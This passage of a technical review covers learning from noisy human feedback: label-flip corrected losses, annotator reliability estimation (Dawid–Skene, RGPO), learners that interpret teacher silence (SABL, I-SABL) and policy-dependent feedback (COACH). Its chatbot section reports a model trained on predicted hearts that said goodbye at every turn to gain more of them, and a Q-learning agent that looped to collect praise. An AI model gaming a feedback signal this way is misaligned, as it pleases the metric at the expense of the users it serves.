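corrected loss = [(1−ε) × L(label) − ε × L(flipped label)] / (1−2ε)

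Call the loss for the true preference T and the loss for its reverse F. The label is correct with probability 1−ε and flipped with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

{(1−ε)[(1−ε)T − εF] + ε[(1−ε)F − εT]} / (1−2ε)

= [(1−ε)² − ε²]T / (1−2ε) = T

The F terms cancel, and (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1−2ε, so on average the learner trains on the same loss as it would with clean labels.

The method gets worse as ε approaches one half, because the denominator approaches zero. At ε = 0.1 the two losses have weights of 1.125 and −0.125. At 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, and at 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5, so the result depends on small differences between large numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1−2ε)², which means about 25 times as much data at ε = 0.4 as with error-free labels, and about 2,500 times as much at 0.49. At one half, the labels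 contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Under the 10% assumption, Christiano's formula makes the learner nearly ignore a label that strongly contradicts the current scores. The corrected loss instead increases the influence of every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected method by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected method had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the flipped labels. Conservative DPO, a common alternative that adds the flipped term instead of subtracting it, reached 0.83.

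These flips matched the method's assumption exactly, and the method was given their rate. For a set of real human comparisons with an unknown error rate, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. The corrected method again did better than DPO. But the held-out labels came from the same data set, so they would contain any mistake that annotators tend to share.

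### Finding out who is reliable

A single error rate treats all annotators as equally reliable. If several people label the same items, their pattern of agreement can show who makes more mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed this method for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and the truth is not available.

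Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each compare the same thousand pairs of answers. Either answer is equally likely to be better, and the three make their mistakes independently. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. For each person, define a as twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two people, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their a values:

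Ana × Ben = 0.48, Ana × Carl = 0.16, Ben × Carl = 0.12

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of Ana's value. Her value is therefore 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Carl's is 0.2, so they are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns. Even with three, the equations fit equally well if everybody is usually wrong, so the method needs the assumption that most people do better than chance.

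These estimates can overturn a majority vote. If Ana prefers the first answer and the other two prefer the second, the odds in favour of the first are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, so the probability that Ana is right is 60%.

For larger problems, the Dawid–Skene method uses expectation-maximization (EM). It can start with the majority answers, count how often each annotator disagrees with them, use those error rates to recompute the probable answers, and repeat. Each annotator's error rates are kept in a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each response for each true answer. This table can capture habits such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult.

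### A separate β for each annotator

Dawid and Skene's error rates don't depend on how close two options are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common alternative that keeps the Bradley–Terry model but gives each annotator their own β. Someone with β = 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 4. At β = 2, the figures are 88% and more than 99.9%. Because only the product of β and the reward difference matters, we can estimate from the data that one annotator's β is four times another's, but not what either value is.

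*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that every teacher's β is known in advance and uses these values to decide which teacher to ask. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a procedure for estimating β and allows for some teachers costing more to consult.

Evidence is mixed on how much an error in β matters for these decisions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that using the correct value is particularly important when the learner chooses its own questions. A default β that is too low makes comparisons look less informative than they are. But *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a simulation in which each annotator has a different β for different kinds of conversation. Adding random errors of up to 3 to these values did not destabilise the method.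 All of these errors were overestimates, so the simulation didn't test a β that is too low.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to language-model training. Their system, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first fits a confusion matrix for each annotator, with three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then picks the most probable answer for each pair and drops the pairs where that answer is a tie. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers.

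RGPO then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. It leaves out votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability, and calculates the entropy H of the result, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With the scaling that Huang and colleagues used for their main DPO result, the loss for a pair has the weight

½ × [tanh(1 − H) + 1]

If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the weight is 0.51, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs the same.

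Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. These results are for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref. Both benchmarks measure how often the model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for answer length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
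| DPO without the pairs annotators were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from estimating reliability. Part of the effect may come from discarding difficult pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. Removing the pairs that annotators felt least sure about gave half the gain on Arena-Hard, but much less of it on AlpacaEval. The benefit also varied by model, and Qwen2.5-7B's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO on the same data.

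The reliability scores should be interpreted with some caution. In MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so they reflect a lack of data more than poor work. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator. Each of the resulting six "annotators" may be a mixture of people, which makes it hard to know what their reliability scores measure. RGPO still improved most of the HelpSteer2 scores.

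### When errors depend on the question

Advise, the corrected loss and the Dawid–Skene method all assume that an item's true answer is the only thing about it that affects the chance of a mistake. In practice, some items are harder than others. Even the artificial trainers in the table-wiping study showed this. The trainer that had earned the most reward itself had learned little about situations off its usual route, and a trainer with broader experience taught better. A single error rate would not accurately describe the first trainer's advice either on that route or off it.

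Huang and colleagues say that their method does not unfairly penalise people who label many ambiguous pairs. This claim seems too strong, because a confusion matrix has no entry for difficulty. The method can allow for a hard pair only when it classifies the pair as a tie.

Errors that people share cause a more serious problem. Suppose three annotators are each right 95% of the time on 80% of pairs. In each of the remaining pairs, one answer is confident but contains a factual mistake, and each annotator prefers it 80% of the time. Each annotator's true accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 86% of pairs, so the Dawid–Skene method would estimate their accuracy at 92%. On about half of the misleading pairs, all three choose the wrong answer, and the method then gives that answer a probability of more than 99.9% of being right. Its estimates reproduce the agreement rates exactly, so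 the problem can't be detected from the labels.

The corrected loss fails on the same data, even when ε is set to the correct average error rate of 0.2. On the misleading pairs, 80% of labels are wrong, and the average corrected loss equals F, the loss for the reversed preference, so the model fully learns the wrong answer. Giving each annotator a separate β doesn't help either, because any positive β still makes the better answer the more likely choice.

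Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, which calls for a different kind of model. If three annotators always prefer short answers and two always prefer detailed ones, a method that starts from the majority vote will treat short answers as correct and the other two annotators as unreliable. RGPO would then reduce the influence of those two votes on the agreement weight. The three-to-two split would look more like a consensus, and the pair of answers would count for more in training than if all five votes had equal weight.

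Yamagata and colleagues suggested that when the estimated reliability is low, whoever runs the system should check both the teacher and the goal the engineers have set. Asking the same person the same question again would help to distinguish carelessness from a difference in taste, because a careless annotator will often contradict their first answer. People can repeat a misconception as consistently as a preference, so someone also has to check a sample of the answers independently to find misconceptions.

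## SABL: what a teacher's silence means

TAMER and Advise both skip any step that gets no feedback. This wastes information if the teacher stays silent for a reason. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them after mistakes, so a dog that gets nothing has probably done something wrong. If an owner only ever scolds, silence means the dog is doing fine. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes two learners that can use this evidence. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) assumes in advance when the teacher stays silent, and I-SABL ("inferring" SABL) estimates this from the feedback.

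### The feedback model

Like Advise, the model assumes that the teacher has one right action in mind for each situation. After the learner acts, the teacher judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The teacher then decides whether to respond. If the action seemed right, the teacher stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If it seemed wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. This gives the following probabilities:

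| Signal | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1−ε)(1−μ+) | ε(1−μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1−μ−) | (1−ε)(1−μ−) |
| Silence | (1−ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1−ε)μ− |

The two silence rates describe the teacher's strategy. A balanced teacher responds to most actions, right or wrong, so both rates are below one half. A reward-focused teacher praises most right actions and stays silent after most wrong ones. A punishment-focused teacher punishes most wrong actions and stays silent after most right ones. An inactive teacher rarely responds to anything.

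Suppose a dog can run in four directions, each equally likely to be right. The teacher is reward-focused, with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The chance of silence is then 0.14 after a right move and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the dog runs left and the teacher does nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is right) = (0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05

One silence has lowered the probability from 25% to about 5%, and each of the other directions rises to about 32%.

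A learner that wrongly assumes a punishment-focused teacher would swap 0.14 and 0.86, and the same silence would raise the probability to about 67%. The dog would then run left again. The real teacher punishes only about one wrong move in ten, and the learner gives two silences more weight than one punishment, so the learner would become increasingly confident in its mistake.

The silence rates don't affect how SABL weighs praise and punishment. At ε = 0.05, praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, whatever the teacher's strategy. If the two silence rates are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it has no effect on SABL's estimate. SABL then weighs labels exactly as Advise does with C = 1 − ε.

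Even a balanced teacher's silence can be informative. A teacher who stays silent after 40% of right moves and 10% of wrong ones counts as balanced, because both rates are below one half. But one silence from this teacher raises the probability in the dog example from 25% to 53%.

### How I-SABL infers the strategy

I-SABL has two unknowns, the right actions and the silence rates. If it knew the right actions, it could estimate the rates by counting silences. If it knew the rates, it could use silences to help find the right actions. It therefore uses expectation–maximisation (EM), as Yamagata and colleagues did to estimate error rates. After each new piece of feedback, I-SABL does the following:

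1. It guesses a right action for every situation at random.
2. Treating that guess as correct, it works out how well each possible pair of silence rates explains all the feedback so far.
3. It averages over these pairs, giving more weight to those that fit better, to find how much one silence should count for or against an action. Call this number β.
4. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest score, which is α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences, where α is the logarithm of (1−ε)/ε.
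5. It returns to step 2 with these actions as the new guess, and stops when none of them changes.

With ε = 0.05, α is about 2.9. If I-SABL put all its probability on μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, β would be about −1.8. An action with one praise and two silences would then score −0.7, below the zero that an untried action scores.

I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can learn from silence. If a teacher has never responded, the learner may have been wrong every time with a reward-focused teacher, or right every time with a punishment-focused one. Both explanations fit equally well, so EM will settle on whichever is closer to its random first guess.

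A single instance of praise can indicate what a teacher's silence means. Suppose a rat comes from the left four times. The dog runs up, right and down the first three times, and the teacher doesn't respond. The fourth time, it runs left and the teacher praises it. Left is now probably the correct answer, so the three earlier moves were probably mistakes that the teacher let pass. Silence from this teacher therefore seems to mean "wrong", and the learner can apply that to rats from every other direction.

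### How people use silence

Loftin and colleagues tested the learners with an online game much like this example. A dog stood in the middle of a field, and a rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The learner did not know that neighbouring points called for the same direction, so it had to learn 12 separate answers.

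The volunteers were students and members of online dog-training groups. Loftin and colleagues also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The researchers classified each training session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones.

| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
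|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Neither column is a good estimate of what people in general do. Dog trainers often learn to reward and not punish, and in the first volunteer study, participants with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. Loftin and colleagues also excluded Mechanical Turk sessions in which the learner got less than half of the answers right, to remove people who were making no effort. This may also have removed people whose strategies the learner couldn't handle. In both groups, very few people used silence mainly as approval.

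The learner's appearance did not significantly affect teachers' strategies. In two further experiments the dog cried out when the teacher punished it, and 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 14% and 10% for a silent dog. Loftin and colleagues concluded that such conditions influenced people's choices, but their tests found no significant differences.

People made mistakes in about 8.5% of their explicit signals in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk experiment. One participant described hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble with timing, which SABL doesn't model. Nobody can tell how often people misjudged an action and then stayed silent.

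### Did reading silence help?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One skipped silent steps, as TAMER does, and the other counted them as zero. SABL learned all 12 answers in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

This result supports treating feedback as evidence about which action is right, but it doesn't show whether silence is informative, because SABL assumed equal silence rates and so ignored silence. The result may also be partly due to SABL using only the last signal for each move, which let people correct a slip, whereas the numeric learners added up every button press.

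In the second study, which tested the use of silence, I-SABL learned all 12 answers in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL with equal silence rates. I-SABL was significantly faster at reaching 100% correct, but the two were about equally fast at reaching 50% and 75%. This is consistent with I-SABL needing some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

SABL's success rate fell from 53% to 23% between the studies, probably because more of the second group were dog trainers. About three-quarters of sessions in the second study began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44% in the first. The second study therefore favoured I-SABL, whose advantage would probably be smaller with teachers like the Mechanical Turk workers.

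Many people also dropped out. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report that 71 of the 126 participants in the first study finished training at least one dog, as did 26 of the 43 in the second. The results leave out abandoned sessions, so they may overstate how well these learners work with an impatient teacher.

A simulation measured the effect of a wrong assumption more directly. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid, and the teacher wanted it to reach one of 48 possible goals, sometimes while avoiding one or two kinds of obstacle. This gave 192 candidate policies. The simulated teachers had ε = 0.05 and silence rates of 0.1 or 0.9. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

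| Learner | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| SABL assuming punishment-focused | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time with the two teachers whose silence carried information. Misreading it was far worse, because the learner usually never found the policy. I-SABL avoided both problems, with a modest drawback.

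I-SABL also needed only about 15 explicit feedback signals from the punishment-focused teacher, compared with 37 for the version that assumed a balanced teacher. As the learner improved, this teacher had less to punish, and I-SABL treated the growing silence as approval.

I-SABL's task was easier in the simulation than it would be with people. The algorithm had to choose among only three strategies, one of which was exactly right, and it was given the error rate.

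### Silence in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues also tested how Advise should interpret silence. Their 26 participants watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked moves as correct or bad, but stayed silent on 30% of moves on average. The researchers reran Advise on the same labels, counting every silence as "good" in one version and as "bad" in another, and found that treating silence as "good" worked best.

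They also tried to change what people meant by silence. After the first round, they told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other half that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful. On one of the two boards, the average score during learning fell from 413 to 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. Telling people that silence meant disapproval hardly changed the score (410), and even then the learner did better if it counted silence as "good".

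Cederborg and colleagues pointed out that treating silence as approval could work even if people don't naturally use it that way. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and their moves were much better than random. The learner did better when the researchers replaced all the labels with "good" than when they replaced them all with "bad". Suppose 80% of the recorded moves were good and people stayed silent at random. Then about 80% of silences would follow good moves, so counting silence as "good" would usually be correct even though the silence carried no information.

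In SABL's model, the probability that a move is right before any feedback reflects how good the play is, while the silence rates determine how much a silence should change that probability. To find out what the participants meant by silence, one would have to compare how often they stayed silent after good moves and after bad moves.

### Teachers who change strategy

SABL and I-SABL both assume that the silence rates stay the same throughout a session. To check this, Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the strategy in each half separately. In the first study, 84.7% of sessions had the same strategy in both halves. They reported in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 15.6% of the sessions that began as reward-focused.

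This test can miss large changes. A teacher whose silence rate after right actions went from 10% to 45% would count as balanced or reward-focused throughout, depending on their silence rate after wrong actions. Participants' descriptions also suggest that the meaning of silence can change. One participant let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, and punished them later. Another ignored mistakes throughout, but began to reward right moves only some of the time as the dog improved.

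The second kind of change can make a learner abandon the right answer. Suppose SABL correctly assumes that the teacher is reward-focused and has the rates used earlier. The teacher praises a move five times, then stops because the dog clearly knows it. After nine silences, the move's score falls below that of an untried move. This could easily happen in practice, since most people who taught TAMER to play Tetris eventually stopped responding.

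I-SABL would do somewhat better. Silences after a move the teacher had often praised would raise its estimate of μ+, and it would then count each silence less heavily against a move. But it fits one pair of rates to the whole session, so it would also discount the early silences, which did mean "wrong". Loftin and colleagues suggested extending the model to allow for changes in the teacher's strategy, but did not test this.

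### Chatbot users who don't rate

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, labelling messages that got a heart as 1 and all others as 0. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same labels for hearts, thumbs and other reactions to Meta's AI characters.

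At such low rates, one silence is almost meaningless. If users gave a heart to 0.2% of good answers and never to a bad one, a silence would lower the probability that an answer was good from 50% to 49.95%. Labels of 0 can still be useful over a million examples, because the model learns which kinds of message get hearts more often. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot.

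People can react or stay silent for reasons that have little to do with quality. Users often gave hearts as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot with a strong weight on predicted hearts, it received 28% more of them, but the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward refusals. In SABL's terms, μ+ differs between kinds of answer, and the reward model treats a higher silence rate as lower quality.

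Users who don't press a feedback button may still show what they think. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant and found only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. Some of these users may have wanted a second version, but the lack of dislikes doesn't mean they were satisfied.

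Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. More than half contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to detect this feedback, it caught only about 36%, so a message it marks as having no feedback may well contain some. Praise could also mislead, as some users gave it to encourage a model that was complying with harmful requests.

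Some recent systems avoid the problem by not interpreting silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a learner that uses a language model to judge how a user reacted to its answer. If the user says nothing about the answer, the learner records no clear verdict. TAMER and Advise take the same approach. This prevents the learner from misreading silence, but the users who do react may still be unrepresentative.

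*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to correct for unequal response rates when estimating how often a chatbot's answers satisfy its users. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 20 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, 20% of the answers were satisfactory. If dissatisfied users are 16 times as likely to respond, the figure is 80%. The counts fit both explanations equally well, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. I-SABL can resolve a similar ambiguity because one teacher responds repeatedly to the same few situations, so the correct action in some of them becomes clear. A chatbot's ratings come instead from many users who each rate very few answers.

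Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on public data, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who responded selectively. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method was off by 4 to 13 points when given rough prior information about how often people respond and how much more often they do so when dissatisfied, and by 22 to 33 points without it. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get both facts from the feedback channel. But in the example above, the channel shows 20 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down in either case, so the difference in response rates has to come from somewhere else. An operator could ask a random sample of users for a rating, if most of them answered.

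## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner has shown

SABL and Advise assume that a teacher judges the same move in the same way throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people's judgement of a move also depends on how the learner has been behaving. They then designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from feedback that changes in this way.

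### The same step after different histories

The researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a board two tiles high and five tiles wide. The dog started one tile in from the left end of the bottom row, with two garden tiles between it and the goal at the right end. People had to teach it the fastest route that avoided the garden.

Before training, the researchers told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them how it behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the garden. A good dog took the shortest permitted route, which was five steps. An alright dog first stepped left, away from the goal, and then went round the garden in seven steps.

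Each dog ignored all feedback. It took its usual route twice, and on the third run every dog took the "alright" route, so everybody rated the same first step to the left. The rating slider ran from −50 to 50.

| Dog's first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings after a bad dog differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. The evidence that ratings after a bad dog were above zero is weaker, because it comes from a one-sided test with p < 0.05.

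People who had watched their dog walk through the garden tended to praise the same step that got a negative rating when the dog had been alright all along. This difference is the evidence for policy dependence. The negative rating alone would not be enough, because a teacher with a fixed dislike of detours would also have given one, and so would a teacher annoyed that two rounds of feedback had achieved nothing. A teacher who judged only change would have given about zero, since that dog had not got worse. Tiredness can explain why teachers give less feedback over time, but not why they would praise a step that others punish.

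### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures an action against the learner's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

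Suppose a situation offers three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of each depends on what the learner usually does:

| Learner's current policy | V | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action receives +5 while the learner favours the worst action and −5 once it favours the best. Praise for the best action falls to zero as the learner adopts it. Animal trainers deliberately vary their feedback in both ways. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, compares this to school grades, where a B pleases a student who used to get Cs and disappoints one who used to get A+.

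The dog experiment only partly supports this model. If people had rated the step by its advantage, the dog that used to be good should have received the harshest ratings, but its average rating was milder than that of the dog that had always been alright.

Feedback of this kind misleads a learner that averages the signals for each action. Suppose the learner favours the worst action, then tries the middle one twice and gets +5 each time. As the middle action becomes habitual, its rating falls to zero, and after three zeros its average is 2. The learner then tries the best action, gets +5 and adopts it. After two zeros, the best action's average is only 1.67, so the learner goes back to the middle action. A rating of −5 would correct this, but only if the teacher is still watching.

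TAMER avoids part of the problem because it skips steps that receive no feedback. But it is still vulnerable when praise weakens, since a signal of +1 lowers an estimate of +5.

### Putting feedback in place of the advantage

COACH doesn't store an estimate of how good each action is. It adjusts the policy directly, using a standard technique called the policy gradient. Let π(s, a) be the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine it. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the effect of a small change in each of those numbers on that probability. In one situation, the direction that most increases total reward is

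Σ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a), summed over the actions

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. We can therefore subtract V(s) from every Q without changing the sum, which replaces Q with the advantage. The learner takes only one action at a time, so it updates on that action alone and divides by its probability, because otherwise common actions would count too often. With step size α, this gives

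change in θ = α × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × A(s, a)

Actor-critic methods normally train a second model, the critic, to estimate how much better or worse an action went than expected. COACH uses the teacher's feedback f instead:

change in θ = α × [∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × f

Suppose the learner chooses the worst, middle and best actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. It keeps a score for each action and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a signal of +1 for the middle action raises its probability from 20% to 22.4%, and −1 lowers it to 17.8%. A signal of zero changes nothing, so the learner keeps a good behaviour after the praise stops.

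COACH's convergence guarantee requires the average feedback for each action to equal Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The advantage meets this condition. When feedback meets it, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would make it better. The condition is demanding because differences in feedback have to match differences in long-run reward under the current policy. Teachers can't see that policy and have to estimate it from what the learner does.

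### Eligibility traces

If people respond to only a few steps, updating on one action per signal is slow. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At each step, it updates the trace and then the policy:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The first line uses the action from a fixed number of steps ago, to allow for the teacher's reaction time. λ sets how quickly the record fades. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with steps of 33 milliseconds. With λ = 0.95, an action from one second earlier gets about 21% of the credit that the newest action gets. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier still gets 83%.

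Wang warns that long traces can destabilise learning if people give feedback often and signal only whether an action was better or worse than usual. Suppose the learner chooses the best action 90% of the time and the middle one 10%. The actions' advantages are +0.5 and −4.5, which average to zero when weighted by how often each is chosen, so later feedback doesn't systematically favour earlier actions. If the teacher gives +1 and −1 instead, the average is +0.8, and every earlier action in the trace gets undeserved credit. Wang suggests giving teachers separate buttons for frequent comments on single actions and occasional comments on longer stretches.

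### Simulated teachers and a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that maximises long-run reward. Each learner had to cross an eight-by-five board, with 99 runs for each combination of learner and teacher. When the simulated teacher gave the exact advantage, COACH did best. Q-learning still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29%.

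When the teacher praised every correct move regardless of the learner's policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, so COACH's earlier lead depended on feedback that matched its assumption. Under the same feedback, Q-learning moved in loops to collect praise and avoid ending the attempt, as the virtual dog did. The simulated TAMER was also simplified. By the published formula, it added a fifth of each signal to its estimate, whereas full TAMER moves the estimate towards the signal, so the 29% may not apply to the full method.

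The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller, using buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +4 button used the longer trace. COACH learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, such as following the ball, but failed at two that the trainer taught in parts. One was going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After training with the cylinder, TAMER forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. For the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. This second failure is weak evidence about policy-dependent feedback, because TAMER's short credit window could not cover the whole sequence.

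The researchers also constructed a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn the praised behaviour. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay with many rapid button presses, which TAMER summed into a large signal, and then taught it to move forward. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot moved forward. The single press was much smaller than the reward TAMER predicted for staying, so it pulled that prediction below the one for moving forward. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

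These demonstrations show that COACH can work on a real robot. However, the trainer deliberately used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so it remains unclear from them how well it works for people who don't know the algorithm.

### Reusing old feedback in Deep COACH

Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to learn more from each feedback signal by storing up to ten steps that led to it and training on them repeatedly. In Minecraft, it took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals per task to learn to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room.

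If feedback is relative to the learner's current policy, it can be outdated by the time it is reused. If the teacher praised the middle action when the learner favoured the worst one, that praise will still push the learner towards the middle action after the learner has found the best one. Deep COACH multiplies each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. This gives less weight to actions the learner has since abandoned, but it can't turn outdated praise into criticism. Late in the patrol task, updates from stored feedback sometimes made the learner cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, a common problem in neural networks, but outdated feedback may have contributed.

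### The missing discount

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, pointed out that COACH's updates ignore this factor. They considered teachers who give the immediate reward for each step, teachers who mark an action 1 if it matches their target policy and 0 if not, and teachers who give the advantage.

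In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, so the learner should go right. If the teacher gives immediate rewards and the trace doesn't fade, COACH compares 14 with 10 and goes left. Setting λ to 0.5 would fix this example, but COACH would still weight early and late decisions in an attempt equally, whereas the discounted objective gives more weight to early ones.

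Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three types of feedback. Their detailed analysis supports this only for immediate rewards and right-or-wrong marks. They accept that COACH should converge if the teacher gives the advantage as feedback.

Their repair, episodic COACH or E-COACH, restarts the trace at the beginning of each attempt, doesn't let it fade, and multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t:

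θ ← θ + α × γ^t × f × e

In the example, E-COACH counts the second reward at half its value and so goes right. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges for all three types of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or another point where the gradient is zero. It also performed well with all three in simulations on a ten-by-ten board.

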